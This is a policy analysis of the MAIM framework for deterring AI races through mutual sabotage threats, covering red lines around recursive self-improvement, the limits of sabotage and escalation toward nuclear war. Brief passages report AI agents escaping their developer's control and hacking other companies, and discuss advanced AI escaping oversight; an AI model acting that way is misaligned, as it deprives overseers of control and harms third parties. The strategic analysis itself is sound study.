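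Supporters of sabotage threats would say that Rideout fails if a fully automated research program turns a six-month lead into five years' worth of progress. A follower might then never catch up, and its countermeasures would be obsolete by the time they were ready. *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes the same criticism, warning that riding out the transition may "merely postpone strategic irrelevance."

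Hendrycks and colleagues would also object to the hardening, since they liken a fortified data center to a missile shield. Under Frelinger and Mueller's approach, it is more like a missile silo, which keeps the peace because it can survive an attack. Each comparison fits some data centers. Protecting the computers that run hospitals and power grids threatens nobody, while protecting a cluster where AIs are designing their successors could take away a rival's last chance to stop that work. A government could harden the first kind and leave the second exposed, but rivals would need some way to check which was which.

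The Cold War model also had more time to develop. The United States took fifteen years after Hiroshima to put nuclear missiles on submarines, and an essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary* argues that AGI will leave less time to adapt. Military planning usually moves slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the newest American nuclear missiles, fighters and submarines are supposed to stay in service until late this century. An agency might patch software within days of discovering a new threat, but a new kind of ship or interceptor would take years.

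*Analytical Evaluation Report* doubts that new agencies would speed things up, since they often add layers of coordination, and doubts that so much hardening and duplication would be cheap. It also finds a contradiction in the proposal for an intelligence center. Frelinger and Mueller criticize MAIM for assuming that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet they expect the center to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. Spotting dangerous uses is probably easier when an army has to build and test the weapons in the open, but the criticism is hard to answer for cyberweapons, which an army can prepare on the same computers it uses for everything else.

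### A promise not to attack

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backward by having each power constantly threaten to strike first, which nuclear deterrence was meant to prevent. Mazarr, who had already criticized the framework with two RAND colleagues, wants the United States and China to make these commitments instead:

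- Each would formally promise not to attack the other's AI development, and the United States would make this official doctrine.
- The United States would back the promise with public assurances and some openness about its intentions.
- The two countries would work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that China did not conclude that Washington meant to subjugate it.

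Mazarr admits that the United States and China don't trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. He would also have the United States gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society much more resilient. Resilience is the most important part of the plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It includes dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity, public training, disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed. The United States would keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with using superintelligence against it.

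India and Pakistan made a promise like this in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of the sites covered every January since 1992, even after they fought in Kashmir in 1999. Such a promise can therefore last between countries that deeply distrust each other. But a government might expect a rival's superintelligence to make it powerless, and neither India nor Pakistan expected that of the other's reactors.

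Mazarr thinks governments are unlikely to face a moment like that. He expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to improve some fields much sooner than others. Even a brilliant AI would have trouble predicting the results of its actions in fields as complicated as biology or strategy, and people would still have to validate its discoveries and build factories to use them. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) similarly suggest that AI may take longer to change the balance of power than some enthusiasts claim.

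If Mazarr is right, neither country would gain a lead the other could not survive, and no single advance would be worth a war. The bigger danger would be a series of separate emergencies, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on the power grid, and bombing Chinese data centers would prevent few of them. He also thinks Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. That fits Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which describes Chinese developers pursuing other kinds of progress because of shortages and Beijing's priorities.

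The events of 2026 give this view only partial support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March Anthropic had "stumbled upon" an AI that could hack as well as a nation-state. In April the company announced an effort to head off the cybersecurity crisis that might follow. The advance was uneven, as Mazarr expected, and it did not let anyone dominate the world. But it is hard to call the advance gradual when defenders had about a month's notice of a capability that strategists had worried about for years.

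Supporters of sabotage would agree that most progress is gradual but say they worry about the exception. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone writing as a co-author of the framework argued that a fully automated research program would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. A promise not to interfere would protect the program during those months. Mazarr could exempt such programs from the promise, but he would then need a red line and a way to monitor it, which would make his proposal much more like MAIM.

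His plan also has conflicting aims on secrecy. He wants each country to reassure the other and to know as much as possible about the other's AI, yet he suggests hiding parts of the American AI system to protect it from attack. If China did the same, American intelligence agencies would have a harder job, and each government would have to trust promises about projects it couldn't see. The two countries could reduce this problem by hiding only the locations of their backups and staying open about what they are training.

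### Fortify, conceal and retaliate

Mazarr would keep the ability to retaliate so that neither the United States nor China could dominate the other. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney sketch how the United States could use the same tools to try to win. It would harden its AI projects against attack and hide their status so that China would not know where or when to strike. It would also commit in advance to massive retaliation, so that even a successful attack would leave China worse off.

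Wildeford and Delaney call this a risky strategy, and say nobody yet knows whether the United States should accept mutual vulnerability or resist it. But they take the case for resisting seriously. A standoff in which each power can veto the other's AI would lock in the present balance of power. The United States would give up the chance of a decisive victory, and with it the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. American politicians might also find it hard to negotiate under a Chinese threat, since opponents would accuse them of giving in to blackmail. Wildeford and Delaney do not think resisting is obviously more dangerous than a sabotage standoff without agreed red lines.

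This option is worth its risks only if the winner's lead would be large and lasting, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind, could probably steal an American model, and could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate. Under those conditions, the United States might run a great risk of war for an advantage that soon disappeared.

If the lead would be decisive, China would have a stronger reason to attack before the United States got it. According to a RAND study quoted in Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, preventive attacks are most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to come quickly and the first mover to stay ahead. An American government that chose this strategy would be acting on those beliefs and encouraging Beijing to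 share them.

The most dangerous time might be before the defenses were finished, while Chinese leaders still thought an attack would work. Secrecy could increase the danger, because if China could not tell whether an American project was six months or five years from superintelligence, cautious planners might assume six months.

Massive retaliation would also be a poor response to quiet sabotage. A president might be unable to trace the sabotage to China, and might not want to start a war over it anyway. China could therefore keep interfering at a level too low to provoke retaliation.

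Supporters of sabotage threats prefer to keep both countries' projects vulnerable. Another commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that even as new methods make AI projects harder to attack, states could agree to keep their computing power in a few places and disclose where it is and what it is used for. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and five other forecasters, goes further, describing a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and deliberately adopts "mutually assured compute destruction."

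### When the danger is the AI itself

Being able to withstand the Chinese military would not help the United States much if an AI escaped its makers' control, because the AI might already have access to the networks the defenses were supposed to protect. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not begin to explain this publicly until the end of July. The agents were far from superintelligent, but they escaped without anyone winning a race or starting a war.

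Mazarr accounts for this problem by including alignment and control work in his resilience program, along with a system for reporting incidents. Such preparations could limit the damage from a loose AI that shut down hospitals or power stations. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe running another of the Day After AGI exercises four times. The participants wanted the government to have resilient infrastructure and response plans in place before anything went wrong.

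Small Wars Journal (2026) explains why these preparations would have to be local. After a hurricane, unaffected states can send crews and supplies, but an AI-enabled attack could cause emergencies in many places at once and leave few states free to help. The article recommends learning from Sweden and Taiwan, which have extensive civil defense programs. Another RAND report proposes involving individuals, companies and local governments as well as the federal government, drawing on civil defense and on preparations for terrorist attacks after 2001.

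Local generators and trained volunteers would not save anyone from the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky expects, which could defeat every defense people prepared. Some forms of resilience might even help it. If a company copied its model to a dozen protected sites with their own power, the model would be harder for China to destroy, but the company would also have more sites to shut down if the model got out of control.

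RAND has since proposed a broader strategy, called Freedom of Action, that would give the United States more ways to respond. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, the government would invest in AI safety, track who has how much computing power, develop technology to verify possible agreements and prepare emergency plans. These tools would help a government withstand a rival's breakthrough, but they could also help it join a halt if it decided that the AI itself was the greater danger.

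## Would the threat stop a determined state?

A government could believe a rival's threat of sabotage and still decide to build superintelligence. If many governments would do so, states would have to keep carrying out the threat, and it would no longer work as a deterrent. About a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) explained in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* why this might happen. They pointed out that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its AI program or a rival sabotages it. The threat therefore gives the state little reason to stop.

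### Little to lose by trying

If the only penalty for parking illegally were having to move the car, drivers in a hurry would park wherever they liked, because getting caught would leave them barely worse off than obeying the sign.

Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the objection is. Suppose again that success is worth ten times what it costs to try, say 100 against 10, and that holding back is worth zero. Racing then has a higher expected value than holding back as long as the chance of successful sabotage is below 90 percent. The table shows how this threshold changes when each assumption is varied separately.

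| Assumption | Racing pays until the chance of successful sabotage passes |
|---|---|
| The racer loses only its project | 90 percent |
| The racer also suffers a penalty of 50 if the sabotage succeeds | 60 percent |
| That penalty is 100 | 45 percent |
| A state that holds back gets a reward of 40, which a racer forfeits | 50 percent |
| Protecting the project raises the cost of trying to 30 | 70 percent |

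A month after the RAND commentary, David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, argued similarly in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, which is a weak threat against a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that someone else will. A threat strong enough to deter such a state would probably have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In the table, a penalty of 50 does a lot to discourage racing. But Abecassis notes that strategists usually consider punishment more likely than denial to cause escalation.

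Rewards are a gentler way to get a similar effect, and Abecassis suggests combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI. The table assumes that a state that holds back is no worse off than before. But if the state expects its rival to carry on in secret, it could lose far more by holding back than the 10 it would spend on trying.

Abecassis also suggests that the threat might work better than the table implies, because governments, like people, often dislike large gambles. With an 80 percent chance of sabotage, racing still has an expected gain of 10, but cautious leaders might not want to spend a fortune on something that will probably fail. He isn't confident that this caution would last, since leaders who think their country's survival is at stake may take risks they would normally refuse. Private companies do most of the work, so a government might also let them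 continue because it is afraid to interfere with its best chance of winning.

### What the threat does to a state that races anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND objection in their September 2025 reply to critics. They answer that even if a threat fails to stop a project, it forces the project's owner to spend money on protection and gives the owner a reason to choose safer methods.

The argument about methods is the stronger of the two. Suppose a government can pursue an intelligence recursion, worth 100 if it succeeds, or a slower program run by human researchers, worth 60. Each costs 10. With no threat of sabotage, the recursion would gain 90 and the slower program 50. But if rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping a recursion and only a 20 percent chance of stopping the slower program, the expected gains are 10 and 38. The government would switch to the slower program even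 if it still wanted superintelligence.

The threat gives a government reason to choose a slower program over a faster one only if rivals can tell the two apart and are willing to leave the slower one alone. If they would sabotage both, the government might as well choose the faster one.

The argument about cost is weaker because the money spent on protection also makes the project harder to stop. In the first example, a project facing an 80 percent chance of sabotage has an expected gain of 10. If its owner spends another 20 to bury the data center and guard its networks, and this lowers the chance of sabotage to 50 percent, the expected gain rises to 20, even after the added expense.

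*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper that favors deterrence, argues that a race makes each country speed up to stay ahead, while mutual threats of sabotage slow both countries down. But it concedes that surveillance improved by AI may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects became very resistant to every kind of sabotage short of a missile strike, states could threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

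War games offer a little evidence about what happens when two racing states sabotage each other. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players representing the United States and China often attacked each other's projects covertly. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges having seen only a limited number. The games support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that sabotage would slow a racer, but not their larger claim that the threat of sabotage would keep a state from racing.

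### Seven differences from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven things that make nuclear deterrence work and ask whether MAIM has them. They conclude that it lacks four and may lack the other three.

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| Launching a weapon crosses an obvious line | No obvious line, because AI improves gradually |
| The victim can see an attack coming | Developers could hide their work, and outsiders could misjudge how dangerous it is |
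| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's hackers, or attack with no clear operator |
| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Unclear, because nobody knows what an AI-enabled attack could disable |
| Retaliation is almost sure to succeed | Unclear, because cyberattacks may fail and owners can rebuild or move |
| The weapons do not launch themselves | Unclear, because an advanced AI might escape control |
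| Both sides understand all of this | Governments do not yet think this way |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for MAIM. MAIM works by preemption, they argue, so the saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the target does not need to know who was responsible.

That answers the points about attribution and surviving weapons. The danger that an AI might escape control arguably helps MAIM, because it gives other countries another reason to intervene. The remaining four differences still matter. A saboteur must decide when to act, see enough of the project to know when it has reached that point, and have a method likely to work. The target must also expect all this beforehand, or it won't hold back.

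A government would also have to choose between hiding a cyberattack and using it as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so many cyberattacks could pass for ordinary technical trouble. That protects the saboteur from retaliation. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a laboratory that blames a faulty chip will not recognize the warning.

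A target's threat to retaliate could also make the saboteur's own threat hard to believe, which their reply does not address. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they interpret as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government that took this seriously might decide not to attack an American data center. American officials might then dismiss China's threats, especially since, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence.

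History suggests that frightened governments are less cautious than this. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter the attackers. Countries were more likely to attack if they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they accepted serious consequences when the threat seemed grave enough.

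This makes threats of sabotage more believable, if governments come to fear a rival's AI as much as they have feared a rival's bomb. But most of the countries in danger of attack had no nuclear weapons, so they could have retaliated with much less destruction than the United States or China could.

### How long an attack would set a project back

Even a state willing to attack may achieve only a short delay. Abecassis points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training. If an attacker corrupts the model, they can restore a copy saved before the attack and lose only the work done since. Cyberattacks that destroy hardware are also limited. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. A large AI company may run different kinds of chips at sites with different operators, and staff who notice an attack can cut the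 power before it spreads.

Delaney describes a subtler possibility, in which China hides malicious code in an American model or merely claims to have done so. The United States might be unable to trust the model with military work, even if the training had finished on time and engineers could find nothing wrong. Making the claim would take China very little effort, although it would give the Americans a reason to search for whatever method China might have used.

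It is also unclear whether a state could sabotage its rival repeatedly, which Barnett and Scher raise as a question for research. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of stopping each attempt to build a superintelligence, and the rival tries five times. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has only a 59 percent chance of stopping all five. Its chance would probably be lower, because the rival would learn something from each attack about how to prevent the next.

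The closest historical comparison is with attacks on nuclear facilities. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 such attacks between 1942 and 2007. They found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's nuclear program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less successful because the attackers often missed or did not know where the most important facilities were. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, inspectors found many Iraqi nuclear sites that American planners had not known about.

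Attackers may do better if they can find a bottleneck. During the Second World War, German scientists chose a reactor design that needed heavy water, and their only source was a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies attacked. Advanced chips could be a similar bottleneck for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would hurt a country trying to expand or replace its data centers, but the country would still have the chips it already owned.

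Attacks can also leave a government more determined. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq pursued a secret uranium enrichment program. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, expected Iran to rebuild after a strike, perhaps in residential areas or industrial parks, but more likely deep underground. Attackers might then have to strike again in the following months and years. He noted that Iran had kept its program even though sanctions had cost it hundreds of billions of dollars in income. A government like that would probably not stop after losing one facility.

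The nuclear record suggests that sabotage is more likely to delay an AI project than to end it. The sample is small, however, and governments presumably chose targets they thought they could reach. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in important ways, some of which make sabotage more promising. A six-month delay rarely matters much to a country that will take ten years to build a bomb, but it could erase the United States' lead over China in AI if that lead is only six months.

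Other differences make the threat less promising. A company can send copies of its model to several sites electronically, which a country cannot do with a reactor. The United States and China also have many data centers, and far more money and engineers for rebuilding than Iraq or Syria had for their nuclear programs.

Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks delayed nuclear programs most when they came well before the target was close to a bomb. If the same is true of AI, early attacks would be the most effective. But the 2025 framework would reserve its most serious responses for a recursion, which might start when a project was nearly finished. An attacker who waited that long would have better evidence of the danger but less chance of preventing it.

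### A line that is hard to find

Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as fully autonomous AI research, but a laboratory could approach full autonomy in small steps. It could let AI write its code, then design its experiments, then decide which experiments to run, until a person only reviews the results. The laboratory might never make a single change large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this tactic "salami slicing."

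Recent evidence from Google shows how hard it would be to say which step goes too far. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

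Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI systems that help researchers design new models, generate training data and fix errors. He did not claim that the process ran by itself, and he said humans would continue to oversee it (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). AI agents already control part of the computing power that Google uses to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

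The October report and the November interview can both be right. AI could do a growing share of the tasks without speeding up the whole process much if researchers still had to wait for human decisions or for chips. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, so the situation may have changed. Google had not started an intelligence recursion as *Superintelligence Strategy* defines it, because people were still involved. But if China had drawn its red line at "recursive self-improvement," the head of Google DeepMind would have said publicly, in a newspaper interview, that his laboratory had crossed it.

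A foreign intelligence agency would find the distinction even harder to make. It would need to know how much the human researchers still contributed, and whether their approval had become a formality. It could not learn this from satellite images or the building's electricity use.

Moving the line earlier would not solve the problem by itself. Abecassis notes that a company can make a model better at AI research without trying to, because general improvements in programming also help with that. Developers struggle to predict how capable their next model will be. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, for instance by giving it better tools, so a system that tested as harmless in January might not be harmless in June.

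### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics exaggerate the need for a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested this threat by shutting down the American power grid. Many laws require people to behave "reasonably" and still influence what they do. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

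These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they involve acts that a government can easily avoid, such as destroying a power grid. AI companies, by contrast, could drift toward a recursion just by using their own products to save time, and they would make money at every step. To stay safely away from a vague line, a government might have to make its companies give up a lot of profitable work that was never dangerous. It would be tempted to go a little further and see whether anyone objected.

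Threats did not stop Iran from moving closer, over many years, to being able to build a nuclear bomb, though it did not build one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that from October 2023 until about April 2024, Iranian leaders probably thought this helped them, and that it does seem to have discouraged a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's allies at first. But stopping short of a bomb did not keep Iran safe, and the program eventually made it less secure.

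Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify the line by talking to each other and, if that fails, by responding mildly to early violations. They also want inspections, which would let states set more precise limits. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't threaten convincingly until it knows what its rival is doing, which is what the inspections are for. Spying may solve this, since even partial knowledge could support a first demand for access. But if the spies had learned very little, the state might have to threaten a visible target, such as the rival's ordinary data centers.

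Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, writes in AI Frontiers that governments can count a rival's chips and data centers, but that these may be poor guides to its progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let the company use much less hardware than American laboratories. Progress might also come in sudden bursts, or from many laboratories at once. Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. He also worries that it might overlook a new design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Better spying would help, but an agency that learned enough to judge a rival's progress could also steal the rival's methods, which might speed up the race.

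### Enough time to interrupt

Even if a government could recognize a recursion, it would need time to act before the recursion produced something the government could not stop. Abecassis thinks the process might be too fast for that, and he calls this stage about as late as a government could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

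Either could be right, since nobody has run a recursion. But even a fairly slow one would put a lot of pressure on the government watching it. Suppose officials need two months to confirm that a recursion is under way and another month to agree on an attack and carry it out. If the recursion advances at ten times the ordinary pace, the project will make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. If the recursion takes only six weeks, it will finish before the attack.

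Delaney points out that a very slow recursion would cause a different problem for MAIM. Rivals would have plenty of time to respond, but they might also keep up, in which case nobody would gain a decisive advantage and rivals would have less reason to attack. The threat would work best if the recursion were fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to interrupt.

Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centers. Outsiders can monitor these more easily than research, and an attack would come early enough to matter. MIRI's draft agreement similarly limits clusters and training. But governments would delay many useful AI systems in order to stop a few dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for an earlier line if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence. An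 earlier line would make deterrence more workable but give up some of the freedom to develop AI that makes MAIM attractive to governments.

### One estimate of the odds

In December 2025, Delaney put rough probabilities on three claims that the framework depends on, using China as the country that threatens and the United States as the one that races:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence: 70 percent.
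- If so, China would attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months: 60 percent.
- If both of those were true, the United States would back down instead of risking a world war: 60 percent.

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 percent, which is the chance that China delays AI development by at least six months and the United States then gives in. Delaney describes it as the chance that the threats and attacks cause a delay of at least six months. But the second claim already includes that delay, so the chance of the delay alone is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6).

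The 25 percent figure leaves out one way deterrence could work. If the United States expected sabotage and therefore never tried to race, China would have nothing to attack. The second claim would then be false, even though the threat had the effect its supporters wanted. Delaney recognizes that the United States might hold back for this reason, but the multiplication does not count that outcome as a success. The chance that MAIM restrains the United States in some way could therefore be higher than 25 percent.

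The product is sensitive to fairly small changes in the three probabilities. If each claim had a probability of 50 percent, the product would be 12.5 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 51 percent. Someone could therefore accept the structure of the argument and still think success was unlikely, or about as likely as not.

The numbers also tend to rise and fall together, because China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to back down, and the United States is more likely to back down if it thinks the attacks will keep working. Moving American data centers underground would make both less likely. Delaney bases the last 60 percent partly on the beliefs that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and that Americans care much more about avoiding a major war than about dominating the world. China might also make it easier for the United States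 to give in by agreeing to limit its own AI.

Delaney separately asks whether such a standoff would last the years or decades that safe development might take. That would depend heavily on verification, because a country that could not check on its rival would be tempted to break out of the standoff first.

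## Would acting on the threat lead to war?

Delaney's three estimates also imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States then refuses to back down. The United States could refuse without going to war, for instance by continuing its work behind better defenses. But two nuclear powers would then be in a direct conflict that neither had found a way to end.

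The danger would depend partly on China's methods. Delaney lists cyberattacks, sabotage by hired criminals, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons, and he thinks each is much less likely than the one before. China could use nuclear weapons against AI sites directly or explode them high above the United States to burn out electronics across much of the country.

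### From sabotage to war

A president could overlook a ruined training run, but probably not an explosion that killed people in Virginia. Delaney expects China to fear fierce retaliation for a strike on American soil, especially if the United States had publicly promised to retaliate. Such a promise makes an attack less likely but more dangerous if it happens, because a president who didn't respond would seem to have been bluffing.

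A large strike would also be hard to keep conventional. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. China could fire a few long-range missiles with conventional warheads, but American radar operators could not tell them from nuclear ones. In January 1995, Russian operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin before they realized their error. The United States could send bombers to China, but it would probably have to attack Chinese air defenses first, and Beijing might reasonably conclude that a general war had begun.

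A cyberattack is less likely to kill anyone, but its purpose may be unclear. In 2023 and 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into networks that run power, water and transport systems, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a war. If American engineers found a similar break-in at a substation that supplied a large data center, they might not know whether the hackers meant only to interrupt an AI project or were preparing for an invasion of Taiwan. If Washington assumed an invasion was coming, it might move ships and aircraft toward Taiwan, and China might see that as preparation for an American attack.

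The attacker may also damage more than it intends. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also serve hospitals, banks and AI developers. An attack on a company's power supply or internal network could interrupt service to several of these customers. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it might seem more aggressive than the attacker meant. In the worst case, an attack would disable a system the victim used to detect missiles or communicate with its forces, and the victim might think the attacker was about to launch a nuclear strike.

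Faulty intelligence could start a war over a project that was never dangerous. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programs that turned out not to exist. A mistaken strike on a Chinese data center would risk the same retaliation as a correct one without stopping a dangerous project.

Time pressure makes all of these mistakes more likely. If officials think a strike has a 60 percent chance of stopping a project this month but only a 20 percent chance in six months, when the project will have moved underground, they have a reason to attack before they are sure. The project's owner can work this out too, and might attack first to protect it. The danger would continue after someone had won the race, because a state that already has AGI might also launch a preventive attack to keep its advantage, as Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. *Riesgos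 geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a repost of an earlier paper by Mueller, raises the same possibility.

Mueller doubts that any of this would lead to war by accident. He sees strong historical evidence that leaders choose to fight, even if they do so because of false beliefs, and he's not persuaded by the Yeltsin case, since Yeltsin did not launch any missiles. In his view, a misread cyberattack might cause a crisis, but a leader would still have to decide that war was better than the alternatives. Chinese leaders might not want to interfere at all, because they might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use.

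The response to a strike can be small at first. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days. But by March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so its early restraint is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond.

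### What American nuclear policy says

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances." These could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and the systems that control them or warn of an attack. The definition depends on the target rather than the weapon, so a very destructive cyberattack could qualify. The Biden administration's 2022 review used narrower language but still allowed for a nuclear response to a small range of non-nuclear attacks.

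Neither review said whether a data center full of AI chips would count. An attack that only spoiled a training run almost certainly would not, but one that disabled a regional power grid to stop the run might. This is a good reason for a saboteur to prefer precise methods, and for governments to build data centers with their own power plants, as Hendrycks suggested.

The current administration has been rewriting the policy. For more than a decade, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has called for the ability to fight a "limited nuclear war." *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (DeCamp, August 2026) summarized an NBC News report that Colby was drafting a strategy with more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use on or near a battlefield. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026)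 reported that the new options are for regional conflicts and that analysts warned limited nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely. In late November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans (Brett Wilkins, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

The strategy is mainly about war with Russia or China, not AI, but it could affect both sides in a standoff over AI sabotage. China might doubt that an American president would destroy Chinese cities over a data center, since China would then destroy American ones. It might more readily believe a threat to use one small nuclear weapon against a military base. That threat could discourage China from sabotage, but if China attacked anyway, the president would have a nuclear option that seemed usable.

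China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it kept that promise, an American airstrike on a Chinese data center would bring at most a conventional response. Some analysts doubt China would keep the promise if American strikes also threatened its nuclear forces, which might happen if American planes had to destroy radars and missile batteries to reach their targets.

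### Why a shift in power can start a war

Even if both governments understood each other perfectly, they might still fight. In an influential 1995 article on the causes of war, James Fearon explained that a country that is becoming more powerful cannot easily promise not to use its power later. A weaker rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Today each has an even chance of winning everything, so each can expect 40 from a war. In five years, the rising country's chance of winning will be 90 percent. The declining country could then expect nothing from a war, so its rival could demand almost everything. Both countries would be better off today with an agreement that gave the rising one 55 and the declining one 45 than with a war. But the rising country will have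 no reason to honor the agreement in five years, so the declining country may choose to fight now.

Superintelligence could be an extreme case, because the usual ways of holding a country to its promises might not work on the winner. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone who tried to build another AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits, and China would have to trust that the instructions worked. He also notes that an American government able to defeat China might choose not to, because it could lose trade or even some of its own cities by trying, which would give China a little less to fear.

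In his 2025 paper for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would shift power enough to justify an attack. If China could still destroy American cities, the United States could not safely invade it, no matter how rich AGI made Americans or how good their drones became. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and the United States, for all its power, has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon therefore considers neither an all-out race nor a preemptive attack worthwhile.

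He compares a conflict between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. In a crisis over AI, a Chinese government that feared for its survival would probably accept more risk than an American government that hoped for dominance. That supports Delaney's guess that the United States would back down. But if each government thought its survival was at stake, both might keep raising the risk of nuclear war.

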